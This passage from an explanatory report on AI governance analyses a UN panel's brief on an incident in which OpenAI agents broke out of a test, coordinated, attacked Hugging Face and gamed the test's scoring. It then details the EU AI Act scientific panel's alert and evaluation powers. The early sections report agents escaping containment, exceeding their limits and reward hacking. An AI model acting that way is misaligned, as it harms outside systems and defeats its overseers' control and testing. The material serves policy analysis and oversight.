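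Researchers also need to study the agents that did nothing wrong. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, so at most about 6% exchanged messages and 3.5% joined the attack. METR's records cover only agents that took part in the exchanges. If most of the others never had the opportunity to take part, the low rates are not reassuring. If many had the opportunity and didn't take it, the tendency is less general than the press release suggests, and researchers might learn from those agents' records how to train safer ones.

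Researchers could separate the causes further by running experiments in a sealed copy of the test, replacing the impossible tasks with solvable ones and adding a clear order not to touch outside systems. If the misconduct disappeared, better test design would be the obvious remedy. If agents kept trying to get out despite the order, the critics' explanation that OpenAI enforced its rules weakly would seem much less adequate.

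Judging the company requires different evidence, such as what its staff knew about the earlier incidents, when they knew it and why they continued. METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of serious incidents. According to The Decoder, these would focus on the "motives" behind the agents' behaviour. An investigation limited to those motives would repeat the imbalance that Tucker and colleagues dislike, so investigators should also be able to read internal messages and interview managers.

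### What the panel gained by publishing quickly

The brief appeared two months after OpenAI disclosed its role. An earlier one would probably have contained mistakes. Soon after the disclosure, Küsters, in *OpenAI Model Attacks Hugging Face*, described a model that had broken out to steal the answers to its test, and called this a textbook example of reward hacking. By August, after OpenAI had given more technical details, he described a collective of agents that shared what they found. METR then concluded that learning how the scoring worked had mattered more than stealing answers. OpenAI and METR published their full reports on 26 August, leaving the panel only 26 days to use them.

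The panel published its brief on 21 September, giving governments a common account of the incident as their leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly. Bengio addressed the Security Council two days later. Two rounds of review on the climate panel's timetable would have delayed the brief until at least mid-December. By then, many governments would have formed their views from headlines about rogue AI.

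Publishing quickly meant less scrutiny. As with the July report, the UN did not have to approve the text, and the announcement mentions no review by outside scientists. The press release seems rushed, since it repeats a sentence in a quotation from a panel member. That slip is harmless, but a reviewer might also have questioned the word "willingly" or asked for more detail on the company's decisions.

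Tucker and colleagues published their reply 15 days after the brief, which suggests that even a two-week review could have raised their main objections before publication. But such a review would have left the panel only 12 days to write, or made it miss the leaders' meeting. The panel can still answer the objections in a revised version, although governments that read the original in September may never read the revision.

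## The European Union's panel with power to raise alerts

The UN panel had to rely mostly on what OpenAI chose to disclose about the Hugging Face breach. A newer panel of scientists in Europe can send formal warnings under the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. These warnings can lead the European Commission, the EU's executive, to demand a company's documents or test its model.

Article 68 of the Act creates the panel to advise the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. Its members help design tests, advise on which models should face stricter rules and assist national authorities. Under Article 90, they can also send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a particular model.

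### Sixty experts without ties to AI providers

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) limits the panel to 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms. No country may have more than three, and at least four-fifths must be nationals of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway. The Commission chooses the members. Its call for applications asked for a doctorate or equivalent experience, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025).

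Members may not work for an AI provider (a company or other body that puts an AI system or model on the market) or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare their interests, including relevant interests held by close relatives, and the Commission publishes the declarations. The UN panel had not published any such declarations by July 2026.

The rule concerns an expert's own contracts and does not clearly cover an employer's. Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo Research, and Hjalmar Wijk, a METR researcher, are both on the panel, although their organisations test models by agreement with developers. A stricter reading would have excluded some of the most experienced testers. Past employment at a developer does not disqualify an expert either. Panel members Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton both used to work at OpenAI.

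The Commission pays members for leading or contributing to tasks the AI Office has requested, and it covers their travel. Members therefore seem to work unpaid when they start an alert on their own initiative. This is an odd incentive, because an alert matters most when the AI Office has not noticed a danger or does not want to act on it.

Applications closed on 14 September 2025, and the Commission announced the members on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The same step took the UN about three and a half months. By June, the EU's rules for general-purpose models had been in effect for ten months.

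The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page lists at least one national of every EU country among the panel's 60 members. Eleven members come from outside the EU and its three partner countries, including Yoshua Bengio, the UN panel's co-chair. Most members work at universities. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at the University of Cambridge, as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair.

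### What an alert can set in motion

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 90 Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel* reproduces the two grounds for an alert. The panel must have "reason to suspect" either that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or that it meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model meets those conditions if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's 2023 order. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computing. Companies that make models with systemic risk have extra duties, such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents. An alert on the second ground could therefore expose a company that had failed to declare such a model.

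An alert needs the support of a majority of all members, or 31 votes on a panel of 60. An abstention therefore has the same effect as a vote against. If conflicts of interest or absence kept 20 members from voting, an alert would need 31 of the other 40 votes, or more than three quarters. The panel's own rules might make a majority easier to reach, because the regulation allows a "silence procedure", which usually counts members who do not object by a deadline as agreeing.

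The alert must give the company's point of contact, the relevant facts and the panel's reasons. The panel does not have to prove that anyone has suffered harm. The AI Office can ask for more information, and once the alert is complete, it has two weeks to decide what to do. Before taking any measures, the AI Office must inform the AI Board, where the EU's member states are represented.

The AI Office may also close the alert and do nothing. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory notes that come before the binding text, mentions alerts that "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations", according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 163*. But Article 90 says only that the Commission "may" use its powers. The 2025 regulation requires the AI Office to give reasons for refusing the panel's request for information, but not for closing an alert. Closing an alert seems to need an explanation more, since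 a majority of the panel has to support an alert.

If the Commission acts, it can demand documents and information from the company under Article 91. It can also evaluate the model under Article 92, and an alert is one of the grounds for doing so. Under Article 93, it can ask the company to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how evaluations work. The Commission can request a model's source code and weights, as well as access to inspect and change its internal state while it runs. It can require a company to switch off logging so the company cannot watch the tests. Few outside evaluators have had such deep access to a closed model. The Commission can hire independent experts to run the evaluations and can appoint members of the panel without another call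 for applications.

### An invented alert

Suppose a model on sale across Europe can break into the patient-record software used by hospitals in nine EU countries. Three panel members test the attack on an isolated copy of the software, and the model succeeds in 12 of 20 attempts. The danger is specific, and because it affects nine countries, the panel could plausibly call it a risk at Union level.

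The three want to know whether the company saw the same result in its own tests. To ask for its documents, they need the consent of at least 20 members and a rapporteur, a member whom officials have appointed to lead the task. The AI Office has two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate. Suppose it agrees and the company replies three weeks later. Only the rapporteur and up to two appointed contributors may read the reply, so the other 57 members must vote on the alert without seeing some of the best evidence for it.

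The panel then approves the alert with 33 votes, and the AI Office takes its two weeks to respond. Seven weeks have passed, not counting drafting and voting, and nobody has started an official evaluation. The members would have done better to send the alert first, because their 12 successful attacks already gave them reason to suspect a risk and the Commission could have requested the documents itself.

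The Commission now appoints four experts, who find that the attack still works after the company adds a filter. The company can raise concerns about the experts' independence. Its complaint would be fair if one of them had also drafted the alert, because that person would be evaluating their own claims. The regulations require the Commission to consider whether an evaluation would interfere with a member's current work for the panel, but they do not expressly exclude an alert's drafters from the evaluation. The Commission could still avoid the problem by choosing other people.

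After the evaluation, the Commission could ask the company to fix the model or withdraw it. A company that refused, or that had blocked the experts' access, would risk a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, which is €1.2 billion for a company with a turnover of €40 billion. Before any fine, the company would have at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, and it could challenge a fine in court. If the experts had instead found that the attack worked only on an outdated version of the hospital software, the alert would still have been worth sending, but the Commission could have left the model alone.

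### The panel's first six months

There was no public record of a qualified alert by early December 2026. The panel could have sent one without the public knowing, because the Commission can withhold confidential information. But the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, describes the panel's work so far without mentioning an alert.

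In its first two months, the panel could have raised an alert, but the Commission had no powers to enforce a response until 2 August 2026. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* gives a later date, August 2027, for models that were already on the market before August 2025.

The EU also amended the AI Act that summer. The amendment took effect on 27 July, and its most important change was to postpone the rules for high-risk AI systems, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It also gave the AI Office new enforcement powers, according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, but does not seem to have changed how the panel raises alerts.

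In August the Commission used its new powers, without waiting for an alert, to send information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, as Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. On 9 October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, met the panel to discuss loss-of-control incidents, the difficulty of monitoring new models, and AI that improves itself.

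Panel members then contributed questions to further requests from the AI Office to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission asked both companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, including whether the EU was affected and what they had changed as a result. In this way, scientists influenced a legal demand for evidence without accusing anyone. Outsiders can't yet judge how much this achieved, because the Commission has not published the answers.

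The panel met in person for the first time on 23 November. Almost six months after its appointment, it was still defining its initial work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control.

It is also unclear whether the panel could issue an alert about an incident like the Hugging Face breach. Virkkunen called the EU's rules adequate for handling rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). But Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. OpenAI traced the breach mainly to an internal prototype, so it could argue that an alert about the breach would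 be invalid. The panel would have a stronger case for an alert about GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model that OpenAI ran through the same tests.

### Arguments over the new powers

In an open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), three advocacy groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urge the Commission to follow up its requests for information with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also point out that the Act's strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to check those claims. The Commission's power to examine a model directly is well suited to this, provided it has enough staff.

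The technology industry objected to several of the powers while they were still in draft. CCIA Europe's *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026) argued that access to a model should be a last resort, because weights and source code are valuable secrets. The trade association also opposed emergency orders before a full investigation, and said that switching off logging would conflict with a company's duty to keep its model secure. The logging objection is a good one, because a company may need its logs to discover a theft. A neutral party could keep the logs during an evaluation to protect the model without letting the company watch the tests.

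CCIA Europe was less convincing when it objected that the Act does not give the panel the task of conducting evaluations. The Act does not give this task to the panel as a whole, but Article 92 expressly allows the Commission to choose evaluators from among the panel's members. The final regulation kept this option and the emergency orders. It gave companies 21 days to answer preliminary findings, up from 14 in the draft but less than the four-week minimum CCIA Europe had requested. It also let companies comment on the choice of experts.

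### What legal power costs the scientists

Legal power can make scientists more cautious. "Reason to suspect" is a low standard, but members know that an alert could lead to a large fine and a court case, so they may wait for much stronger evidence. An alert must also identify a concrete risk, which rules out general warnings. For example, the UN panel's warning about weak risk management could not support an alert because it doesn't identify a model. Alerts about loss of control will be especially hard to justify because the evidence is so disputed.

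The panel could reduce this problem by treating an alert as a request to investigate instead of a verdict. An alert will often lead first to a demand for documents, which burdens a company far less than a restriction on its model. Weaker evidence should be enough to justify that demand, and the Commission can require stronger evidence before it restricts a model.

The members may also come under pressure, because their names are public and some of their employers need developers' goodwill to get early access to models. A member from such an organisation might reasonably fear that a developer would respond to an alert by cutting off colleagues' access. The 2025 regulation requires members to act independently but does not protect them or their employers from retaliation.

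Pressure can also come from groups that campaign for tougher action. Moës, the vice-chair, has been executive director of The Future Society, one of the groups behind the open letter on enforcement. This is no reason to remove him, but the independence rule deals only with AI providers, and a company facing an alert could object that the rule doesn't cover ties to such groups. Members with these ties could let others draft an alert.

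The rule also excludes useful people. Joëlle Barral can serve on the UN panel while working at Google DeepMind, but she could not join this one. Company engineers know best how staff test and monitor models, and experts who left a few years ago may not know current practice. The panel can learn some of this through public hearings, which its chair may request if at least three members want one. This is a reasonable compromise because company staff can explain how their systems work without voting on whether to investigate them.

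A shortage of officials may limit the panel more than a shortage of independent experts. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff, about one for each company that received an information request in August. By October the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The panel's members can help with evaluations, but most have other jobs. If several alerts arrived at once, the AI Office might have to close some that deserved a closer look to meet its two-week deadline.
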